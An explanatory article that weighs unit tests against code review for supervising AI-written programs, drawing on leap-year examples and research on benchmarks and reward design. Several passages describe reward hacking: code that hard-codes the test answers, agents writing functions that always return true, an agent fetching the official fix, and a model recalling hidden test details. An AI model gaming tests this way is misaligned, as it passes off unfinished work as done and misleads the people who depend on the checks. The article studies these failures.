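# Unit tests versus code review as supervision of generated programs

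## How tests and code review judge a program

Unit tests and code review both check whether a program does what somebody wanted. A unit test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the tester expects. In a code review, a person or an AI model reads the program's text and judges it without needing to run it. Programmers have long applied both checks to each other's work, and they now apply them to programs that AI models write. Developers of those models also use the results in training, so that the models learn to write more programs like the ones that did well.

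### The specification and the tests

A program is written as source code, or just source, which is text containing instructions for a computer in a programming language. Larger programs consist of many small parts, usually functions, each of which takes an input and returns a result. The specification defines which inputs are allowed and what the function should return for each. Sometimes it is a written document, but often it is only an intention in the mind of the person who asked for the program.

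A function that decides whether a year is a leap year is a convenient example because its specification is short and undisputed. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives the Gregorian calendar's rule that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years, which must be divisible by 400. So 1900 and 2100 are ordinary years, 2000 is a leap year, and every 400-year period contains 97 leap days.

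Suppose somebody asks a model for this function and checks the result with four tests. The function should return yes for 1996, 2000 and 2024, and no for 2023. MIT's *Testing* (2025), a reading for the university's course on software construction, defines a test case as a particular input together with the output that the specification requires. A set of test cases is a test suite. This suite looks reasonable, since it includes a non-leap year, two ordinary leap years and a century year.

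Testing every possible input would show whether a function is correct, but most functions have too many inputs for that. MIT's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs and would take more than 580 years to test at a billion tests a second. Testing a sample is also less useful for programs than for manufactured goods. A bridge close to failure tends to show cracks, but a program can work over a wide range of inputs and then fail abruptly at a single one. The Pentium chip's division bug, for example, affected about one division in nine billion.

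### Three programs that pass all four tests

Here are three Python functions that a model might write. The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4, so `year % 4 == 0` means that the year is divisible by 4.

```
# Program A
def leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0: return True
    if year % 100 == 0: return False
    return year % 4 == 0

# Program B
def leap(year):
    return year in [1996, 2000, 2024]

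# Program C
def leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

All three pass. Program C passes even the test on 2000, which appears to check the century rule, because 2000 is a leap year under both the full rule and the crude one.

A reviewer can tell the programs apart by reading them. MIT's *Code Review* (2026) describes review as "careful, systematic study of source code" by people other than its author, and compares it to proofreading. A reviewer who has the calendar rule can match each line of program A to a clause of the rule, and can then argue that the program is correct for every year, including those nobody tested.

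A reviewer can reject Program B in a second. It calculates nothing, and its list holds exactly the years for which the expected answer in the tests is yes, which suggests that the list was copied from the tests. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them is called a special-cased program.

Program C is harder to judge. It applies a general rule in one clean line, but the rule is wrong for three years in every four hundred. Programs like this, whose general rule fits the tests but not the specification, are test-overfitted. A reviewer who remembers the century exception will notice that it is missing, but one who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will approve the program. Reviewers compare the source with their own understanding of the specification, so a review can be no better than that understanding.

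Reading code can also be hard work. MIT's course material includes a deliberately buggy leap-year function that converts the year to a string and inspects the third and fourth characters. Students have to trace by hand what it returns for 2016, 2017, 10016 and 916. It is wrong for 10016 and 916 because those are the wrong characters to inspect when a year doesn't have exactly four digits. It is also wrong for 2000, which the four tests described earlier would have caught immediately.

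Code review can have the advantage over tests in more realistic work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studies people using coding agents, which are models that write, run and edit code by themselves. In one task, the refund logic contained a silent defect. Participants could find it by inspecting the source, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily have exposed it. Some participants had evidence of the defect in front of them and still did not get it fixed.

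The reviewer does not have to be human. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces formal review to the inspections that Fagan described at IBM in 1976, and argues that agents can now replace human reviewers. Such reviews also enforce style and spread knowledge through a team, but only their oldest purpose, finding defects, is relevant to whether program A is better than program C.

### A fifth test

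Suppose the tester adds a test for the year 1900, with the expected answer no. Program C returns yes and fails. Program B returns no because 1900 is not on its list, so it passes. If the tester had picked 2004 instead, program B would have failed and program C would have passed.

| Year | Specification | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
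| 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | no | no | **yes** |
| 2004 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |

Together, the two new tests reject both bad programs as written. But an author who can see the tests can add 2004 to the list in program B, and the program will then pass all six.

The choice of test matters for honest programs too. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the early spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 made that assumption because it simplified the handling of leap years and harmed almost no date calculations, and Microsoft copied the error into Excel so that the two programs would number dates alike. Excel handles 2100 correctly, so a tester who checked the century rule with that year would catch program C but find nothing wrong with Excel. Microsoft keeps the error on purpose, since correcting it would shift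 almost all dates in existing worksheets by a day. Neither running the code nor reading it will settle whether the specification should be the calendar, which Excel violates, or compatibility with old worksheets, which it satisfies.

The usual defense against a program like B is to keep some tests back. A held-out test is one that the author of the program, human or model, never saw. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a set of programming tasks around this idea. The agent gets a written specification and a suite of visible tests to work against, and a second, hidden suite checks the finished program against the same specification. The measure of interest is the difference between the two pass rates:

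$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

When the original four leap-year tests are visible and the tests for 1900 and 2004 are hidden, all three programs score 1 on the visible tests. Program A also scores 1 on the hidden tests, so its gap is 0. Programs B and C each pass one of the two hidden tests, so each has a gap of 0.5.

### Tests as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programs, the reward is often just the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

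*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, builds such rewards from repairs that programmers made to real software. An automated pipeline separates each fix from the tests that came with it and restores the software to its broken state. It keeps the tests as a checker only if the broken version fails them and the repaired version passes. This ensures that the checker can tell one bad version from one good one, but the team points out that the tests may still not match what the instructions ask for.

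With this kind of reward, programs A, B and C each earn a 1, and training reinforces whichever one the model wrote. But if the tester had copied the expected answer for 1900 from Excel, program A would fail, and training would push the model away from the correct rule. *The Verification Horizon* calls it a false positive when a wrong program passes and a false negative when a correct program fails.

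Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured signal without doing what the signal is meant to measure. Program B is a clear case, but usage varies for program C. The Qwen Team reserves the term for an agent that actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet, and treats a wrong program that passes a weak suite as an ordinary false positive. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which includes program C as well as program B. Their broader definition can be measured without guessing the model's intent, but it gives an honest mistake and a lookup table the same number.

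### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback based only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps that lead to it. The distinction became familiar through research on mathematics, where a model writes out its working line by line and then gives an answer. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. A model reached the correct answer, 12, using the false claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Checking only the final answer would give this solution full marks despite the error.

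In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on each step and feedback on only the final answer led to similar rates of wrong answers on grade-school problems. However, reaching right answers with few wrong steps required feedback on the steps or a learned scoring model that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained a scoring model on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. This model picked out correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems, more than a model trained on final results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the second result, left open how far it would apply beyond mathematics.

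*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) takes the distinction over to code generation, and writes the two rewards as

$$R_{\text{outcome}}(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}], \qquad R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{PRM}(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})$$

The outcome reward is 1 if the output *y* is correct and 0 otherwise. For the process reward, a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to judge steps, scores each step *s<sub>t</sub>* given the steps before it. The process reward is the sum of these scores.

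What counts as a step in a program is less obvious. The usual argument is that the source code shows how the function gets from a year to a yes or no, so the code corresponds to the working and the yes or no to the answer. Program B is then like the example with two days in a day, because it reaches correct answers by a bad method. But the source code is also the product the customer ordered. The model's own working, if it left any, is in what researchers call the trajectory, the record of the agent's written reasoning, commands and edits while it produced the program.

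### Three views of the source

Programmers differ on whether to read the code that agents generate. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One would "treat the source folder as a complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the designer wanted. Another said of serious engineering, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

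The black-box developer comes close to holding that a program is right if it behaves correctly on every permitted input, so good tests are the evidence that matters. An opposing view is that the source shows the reasoning by which a program gets its answers, so a reviewer can reject programs B and C without having to find the right test. A third view is that reading the source is useful but does not supervise a process, because the source is a finished product and the process is whatever the model did to make it.

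The disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether a test suite can determine what a program does on inputs that nobody tried. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and the four leap-year tests were not complete. The second is whether reviewers catch what tests miss, given that program C gets past any reviewer who has forgotten that 1900 was not a leap year. The third is whether the source code contains anything more worth judging when two programs behave alike on every input. The fourth is whether a model rewarded according to these verdicts learns to write program A or a version of program B that looks less like a list.

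## The case for judging a program by its behavior

Someone who asks for a leap-year function wants correct answers about leap years. They will probably never open the source file, and an ugly line in it doesn't affect them as long as the answers are right. If the user wants correct behavior, the simplest way to supervise the program is to run it and check its answers.

Running a program can also vindicate a method that a reviewer would not have thought of. Consider a fourth leap-year function:

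```
# Program D
def leap(year):
    return year % (16 if year % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0
```

Program D is correct for every year, but its code does not contain the numbers 100 or 400, so a reviewer who tries to match it to the clauses of the calendar rule may well reject it. When the year is divisible by 25, the program checks whether it is also divisible by 16, because a number divisible by both is divisible by 400. Any other year divisible by 25 is not a leap year, because it is either an ordinary century year, such as 1900, or not divisible by 4, such as 1950. A tester with a trusted list of leap years can run the program on thousands of them in under a second without following this arithmetic, though how much that proves about other years is a separate question.

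Test results are also more consistent than reviews. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had AI models turn 20 months of one software team's review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recent changes. Neither human nor automated reviewers had mentioned 71% of the problems the checks found. Individual reviewers raised anywhere from none to 38% of the problems in the changes they read, and in 65 cases somebody flagged a problem in one change but let the same problem through in another. A test suite nearly always gives the same result for the same program, although some tests fail for irrelevant reasons, such as the version of Python on the machine.

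The missed problems did not obviously matter, either. Later bug fixes touched the lines containing 20 of the 345 problems that Cate could trace, compared with about 17 expected from the rate for other new code in the same changes. But the follow-up lasted between two and 42 days and counted only bugs, so it could not detect code that becomes hard to maintain over several years.

### Where to spend human attention

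The argument for judging systems by outcomes is older than today's coding agents. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organization that built AI tools to support reasoning, contrasts two ways to train an AI adviser on business decisions. One rewards it for decisions that later make money, and the other trains it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Ought preferred the imitation method. Its post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues that measured outcomes are only proxies for what people want, and that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. A system made of parts whose roles people understand might avoid this.

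Ivan Vendrov replied in the comments that processes may not stay easier to understand as they grow. Vendrov expected to be better at predicting the failures of a machine-learning system trained for a known outcome than those of an equally capable human-written system with thousands of lines of code. Carefully chosen inputs can break either system, but they are probably easier to generate automatically for the learned one. Vendrov therefore found it plausible that people should use their "limited budget of human supervision" to specify the outcome better.

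The comparison doesn't carry over neatly to generated programs, because a generated program may itself be thousands of lines of code, but the point about the budget does. Suppose that writing a careful test suite takes four hours and reading one version of a program takes half an hour. With more than eight versions, reading them all takes longer than writing the tests, and an agent may produce nine versions in an afternoon. People who can't read code can also help specify outcomes. An accountant, for example, can say what refund a customer is owed.

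Another commenter on Ought's post objected that a system optimized only for measured outcomes may misbehave in situations unlike those it was trained on. Program C is a small example of this problem. A supporter of Vendrov's position would add 1900 to the tests, but that requires someone to think of that case.

### How a test result becomes a reward

Tests also appeal to AI developers because a computer can turn their results into a training signal without human help. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward for passing every test as the standard recipe for training software agents.

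Each training task starts with an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and a repository with the project's source code. The developers also have tests that they hide from the agent. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has resolved the issue. The others already pass and should keep passing if the agent hasn't broken anything.

The agent explores the repository, edits files, runs whatever tests it likes and stops. Its changes to the code form a patch. A computer then runs all *m* hidden tests on the patched code *s* and records a result *o<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) for each test *t*, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward is the product of the results:

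$$R_{\text{binary}}(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(s)$$

The score is the product of the individual test results, so a patch that passes 49 of 50 tests scores zero, the same as one that passes none.

The agent attempts the same issue several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Xu and colleagues mostly do this by subtracting from each attempt's reward *r<sub>j</sub>* the average reward of the other attempts:

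$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} r_i$$

If one attempt out of four passes, its advantage *A<sub>j</sub>* is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Training then favors the successful attempt over the three failures without anyone having to read the patches. But if all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, an obvious remedy, can favor an agent that does nothing. Suppose 95 of 100 hidden tests protect existing features and the other five check the new one. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.95. An agent that gets four of the five new tests to pass but breaks five old ones scores 0.94, despite having done most of the job.

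When Xu and colleagues trained a model on this fraction, its performance collapsed quickly. The all-or-nothing reward raised the model's success rate from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real projects. They reached 38.3% by giving more weight to tests that few attempts passed and by also testing the agent's intermediate versions. These scores also came from tests, so we can't tell from them whether a reviewer would have liked the patches better.

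Developers had practical reasons to choose tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, notes that software provides executable and deterministic feedback, meaning that a computer can produce it and get the same result each time. Many repositories also include tests that programmers wrote for their own use. By contrast, Lightman and colleagues needed people to label the steps for their scoring model. *SWE-RM* (2025), which proposes a model that scores an agent's work without running it, describes unit tests as widely used in training but points out that developers must first collect reliable ones.

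### More code than people can read

Agents now produce code faster than many teams can review it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors began saying in January that the bottleneck was moving from writing code to reviewing it.

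Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of respondents to a 2026 LeadDev survey named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in that result.

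In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, so their review already adds little to the test results.

A few teams have dropped human review altogether. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a team at the software company StrongDM with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications, and agents write and revise the code until it passes automatic checks. Ordinary tests were not enough, because the agents found shortcuts such as writing a function that always returns true. The team now often keeps its checks outside the codebase, as descriptions of what a user would do from start to finish. A model judges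 what fraction of the resulting runs would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of these checks an hour, the team built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and other services that its product connects to.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026), who visited the team, compares this to hiring an outside testing department, which is expensive but effective. StrongDM's product manages user permissions, and Willison calls security software the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code. The team recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, a price at which Willison finds the method much less interesting.

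Another team, at OpenAI, had agents write all the code for a product, about a million lines. Lopopolo (2026) says in *Harness engineering* that people on the team may review changes but don't have to, and that agents do almost all of the reviewing. The team accepts code that isn't to human taste if it is correct, maintainable and readable for future agents. So the team still relies on review of the source code, even though people do little of it.

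Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, said in July 2026 that he read none of his agents' code and relied on tests and other automatic constraints. Seemann (2026) quotes this in *Releasing AI-generated software* and notes that Martin has since partly retreated from the approach. Seemann first asked how anybody could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading had never been foolproof. He thinks an automated process only needs to do better than the human one, but he doesn't claim that it does yet.

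These accounts come mostly from people who built or chose the systems they describe, and neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo gives a defect rate to compare with that of a team that reads its code. Lopopolo also says that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase holds together over years. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) expects every industry to stop reading most code line by line once it has another good reason to trust the code. How soon that happens depends on how much effort it takes to check unread work and to undo the failures that the checks miss. Osmani discloses helping to build a coding tool.

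Giving up review also removes the person who would normally answer for a change. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation is not ready for this. Seemann expects courts to hold whoever approved the release responsible. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents put responsibility on the person who requested the change and only 14% on the person who approved it.

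### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can reject correct programs as well as pass wrong ones. OpenAI audited two popular benchmarks for measuring what models can do and found many overly strict tests. In both benchmarks, the model gets the description of an issue that programmers resolved in a real project, and its patch is judged by the tests that came with the original fix. The model doesn't see those tests.

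OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). That percentage applies only to these difficult tasks, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

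In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task is to change pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams show the types that programmers have declared. The original fix included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that draws correct diagrams but gives the function another name fails with an error before the tests check any diagram. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked the model to add. For example, the original fix for one mathematics library dealt with three issues, and the tests check all three, but the task description includes only one.

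This can happen without anyone being careless. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to define a standard for every possible solution.

That second audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so it probably overstates the share of tasks whose tests reject correct programs.

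Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

Reviewers also reject good code. They might reject Program D, for example, and Cate set aside 16 of the team's review norms because authors had objected to them, sometimes for good reasons.

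### What it takes to repair a test

Defenders of tests can reply that a bad test can be fixed, and that fixing it once benefits every program checked with that test afterward. In the pylint task, someone could add the name `get_annotation` to the description or rewrite the tests to check the diagrams. In the mathematics task, someone could describe the two missing issues or delete the tests for them.

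Whoever chooses between these repairs has to know what the user wanted and which features of the original fix were accidental. They can't learn this from the original patch, because it contains both necessary and accidental details without distinguishing them. For example, the function name may be irrelevant to someone who only wants diagrams, but essential if other programs will call the function.

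Even experts find it difficult to spot flawed benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* identified overly specific tests as a problem with the original SWE-bench. To repair the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. A later audit found flaws in 82 of those 500.

The repair work involves a good deal of code review. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers examined each flagged task, starting with the description, the tests and the source of the original fix. They were focusing on the specification, as Vendrov recommended, but they had to read code to do it. They also couldn't make every test more lenient, because for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, their most common diagnosis was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. To loosen a test, an engineer has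 to know the specification well enough to say which programs the test should still reject.

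## The case for reading the source

In Ought's post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun also use programming as an example. They observe that programmers trust their algorithms because they "reason about what each function and line does" and about how the pieces fit together. Similarly, engineers couldn't rehearse the James Webb Space Telescope's deployment in space, but they trusted it to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules.

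Stuhlmüller and Byun make two claims for supervising this kind of reasoning. One is that it works where outcomes are unavailable, as with long-range forecasts and policy decisions, whose results arrive years later or never. This claim is weaker for programs, since a test can check today what a leap-year function returns for 2100. But some programs give answers that nobody can check. An engineer who simulates how a new kind of bridge would behave in an earthquake may have no trusted figure to compare with the output, and reading the source is then one of the few ways to judge it.

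Stuhlmüller and Byun also claim that a supervisor who doesn't score outcomes gives the system no outcome measure to game. A reader would give Program B no credit for its list of years, for example. But a reader's approval also becomes a measure once somebody trains a model on it, and the model might then learn to write code that only looks sound. However, Stuhlmüller and Byun want an argument that each component will fulfill its role, not just a reader's approval.

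They also warn that parts of a system can look meaningful when they aren't. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, contains a network that looks like a model of the world, but it need not represent the world in a way people could interpret, because training adjusted all of MuZero's networks together to maximize reward. Something similar could happen to programs written by a model that developers reward only for passing tests. A function called `is_century` might not do what its name suggests, so a reviewer has to read its code.

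### A review as an argument

A careful reviewer works out what the code may assume when it starts, what each step establishes, and what must be true when it finishes. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a way of reasoning about this that computer scientists now write as

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

A reviewer can argue that if condition *P* holds before the code *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then condition *Q* holds afterward. If the condition that one piece of code guarantees is the one the next piece needs, the reviewer can join the two arguments, and so build up an argument for a whole program.

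Lott and Rombach group formal proofs of this kind with a less formal method called reading by stepwise abstraction, because people can do both without running the program. The reader summarizes what the smallest pieces of code do, combines the summaries into a description of the whole program, and compares that description with the specification.

A loop may repeat its instructions any number of times, so the reader can't follow every pass. The reader can instead find an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one.

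The function below should reverse a list. It is a simplified Python version of a Fortran routine that professional programmers checked in Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985).

```
def reverse(items):
    i = 0
    n = len(items) - 1
    while i < n:
        items[i] = items[n]
        i = i + 1
        n = n - 1
```

Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so `i` starts at the front and `n` at the back, and they move toward each other. Let *a* be the original list and *L* its length. If the function is correct, *i* + *n* should equal *L* − 1 at the start of every pass, and the list should look like this:

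$$\text{items}[k] = \begin{cases} a[L-1-k] & \text{if } k < i \text{ or } k > n \\ a[k] & \text{if } i \le k \le n \end{cases}$$

The positions outside the two markers already hold their final values, and the positions from one marker to the other still hold their original ones. This is true before the first pass because nothing lies outside the markers and nothing has changed.

Now consider a single pass. The line `items[i] = items[n]` puts the right value in position *i*. Position *n* should receive the old value from position *i*, but no line puts it there, and the function has just overwritten that value. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] therefore becomes [4, 3, 3, 4]. The reader knows which line is wrong and also how to fix it, which is to swap the two values:

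```
        items[i], items[n] = items[n], items[i]
```

The swap puts the final values in both positions. Adding 1 to `i` and subtracting 1 from `n` leaves their sum unchanged, so the invariant holds for the next pass. Each pass brings the markers two positions closer, so the loop must end. At most one value is then left unmoved, the middle value of an odd-length list, which is already in the right place. The repaired function therefore reverses every list, while a tester can try only some of the infinitely many possible lists.

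A tester would probably have caught the original mistake too, since almost any list of different numbers exposes it. The empty list, [5] and [3, 8, 3] do not, because they read the same in both directions. But a failed test only gives the tester a wrong list, and somebody then has to read the source to find out why it is wrong.

The argument holds only if its assumptions are true, and some of those may concern code that the reviewer isn't looking at. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang describes reviewing AI-written changes to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Models often add a check that a variable has a particular type when the rest of the system already guarantees it. The reviewer has to know about that guarantee to tell that the check is needless, and it may not appear in the changed lines.

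The reasoning can also contain mistakes. Another program in Basili and Selby's experiment, a text formatter, is based on one that Peter Naur wrote in 1969 using the techniques of correctness proofs. Other researchers later found several errors in Naur's program.

### Rice's theorem

No computer can tell, for every program, whether the program is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about what a program computes, as opposed to how its source looks. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no mechanical procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

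No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a correct leap-year function. Suppose one could. For any unrelated program *P*, we could write a function that runs *P*, ignores the result, and then runs a correct leap-year function. The new function would be correct if *P* eventually stops, but incorrect if *P* runs forever, because it would never give an answer. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether *P* stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

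An AI reviewer is also a mechanical procedure, so the theorem applies to it however capable it is. Testing doesn't avoid the problem either, because a tester who runs the new function and waits can't tell whether *P* is about to finish or will run forever.

The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as with the reversal loop, and a reviewer who can't tell whether a program is correct can send it back. ezyang does roughly this before asking colleagues to review a model's work, telling the model to try another way until the change is "obviously correct". This takes little effort when a model can rewrite the code in minutes, although it means rejecting some correct programs, probably including program D.

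### Experiments on readers and testers

Since the early 1970s, researchers have run experiments on how well people review source code in practice. Basili and Selby's is probably the best known, largely because of their 1987 journal article. They recruited 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, in two groups, and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals wrote ground-support software for satellites and had an average of ten years of experience.

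The experiment used four small programs: the text formatter, a plotting routine, the list program and a database of references. Together they contained 34 faults, some of them the original programmers' own mistakes and others added for the experiment. Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each:

- Code readers had the specification and the source, without comments, and used stepwise abstraction. They could not run the program.
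- Functional testers had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the source. They divided the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and also tried values at the edges of those classes.
- Structural testers had the source and wrote tests that together would execute every statement. Only afterward did they get the specification, to check the results.

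The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading the code than they did on average with the two testing methods (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). This surprised them, as they mostly used functional testing at work and believed it was the most effective method. Readers' estimates of the share of faults they had found also correlated strongly with the true share (0.79), while functional testers' estimates showed no correlation.

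The students' results were different. In the first group, reading and functional testing found similar numbers of faults, and structural testing found about one fewer per program. In the second group, which had only 13 students, the methods did not differ significantly. The professionals had more experience, which could explain why their results differed from the students', but they also worked in a different programming language and on a partly different set of programs.

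Readers found more interface faults, such as one part of a program passing the wrong value to another. Functional testers found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch for some input. A team that had the resources for both code reading and functional testing would therefore have reason to use both.

Most later experiments have been less favorable to reading. *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques* (Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo, 2017) puts Basili and Selby's three groups together with four earlier replications and a new one. The table gives the average number of faults participants found per hour.

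| Experiment | Participants | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1982 | students | 1.90 | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Maryland, 1983 | students | 0.56 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| NASA and CSC, 1984 | professionals | 3.33 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| Germany, 1994 | students | 2.11 | 4.67 | 2.92 |
| Germany, 1995 | students | 1.74 | 3.08 | 2.00 |
| United Kingdom, 1997 | students | 1.06 | 2.47 | 2.20 |
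| India, 2011 | students | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Ecuador, 2014 | students | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Reading was fastest in only two of the eight experiments, both by Basili and Selby. Functional testing has a moderate advantage over reading on average across all eight, but the results vary so much that Gómez and colleagues don't regard the comparison as consistent. They suspect that reading depends more on skill than testing does. The table fits this suspicion, but it includes only one group of professionals.

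In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) found a much larger gap between code reading and testing. They ran one experiment eight times with students in Spain and Uruguay, including code reading in six of the runs. Readers found 47% of the faults on average, while the two kinds of testers scored 79% and 78%.

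However, the scoring favored the testers, who got credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, while readers had to report the fault itself. In Basili and Selby's experiment, testers noticed only 70% of the faults that showed up in their own output. If the same was true of Juristo's student testers, they would have noticed about 55% of the faults, and most of their lead over the readers would disappear.

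Counting faults also leaves out the work of finding their causes. Basili and Selby point out that a reader who detects a fault has already located it, while a tester still has to search the source. Runeson and Andrews measured both detection and diagnosis, and found that testers detected more defects, but inspectors traced a larger share of the ones they detected to the underlying mistake.

Even that result has proved hard to repeat. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014), in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*, compared the original experiment with two follow-ups. In one, by the same researchers with the same materials, the two methods found similar numbers of defects. In the other, by different researchers with different programs, the method that had originally done better did worse.

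In *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies and found the results often inconclusive. They advised inspecting requirements and designs but testing code. Nobody can run a requirements document, so Stuhlmüller and Byun's point about unavailable outcomes also applies to the first half of this advice.

### Tired and trusting reviewers

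All of these experiments used small programs that people had written. Juristo's programs ranged from 146 to 209 lines, and the students had up to four hours for each. Reviewers of AI-written programs often have far more code to read.

In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) puts the limit for an effective review at about an hour and 400 lines, after which people get tired and bored. Depierre found no research on how long reviewers need to recover, and so guesses that most developers could manage two such sessions a day. That would be 800 lines, or about four programs the size of Juristo's.

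Reviewers may also be too easily satisfied. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often write new code where they could have reused existing code, making their contributions more redundant than human ones. Reviewers nevertheless responded to the agents' contributions in more neutral or positive terms. Huang thinks reviewers miss the redundancy because the code looks plausible. The tone of their comments is weak evidence for this, since a reviewer may notice the redundancy and not mind.

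Telling reviewers to be suspicious of AI-written code might not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) showed reviewers code written entirely by humans but labeled some of it as the work of a language model. Reviewers spent longer on the code with that label but did not scrutinize it differently.

Giving reviewers an AI-written review to work from has also had disappointing results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which such reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but did not help them find more of the serious ones, save time or feel more confident.

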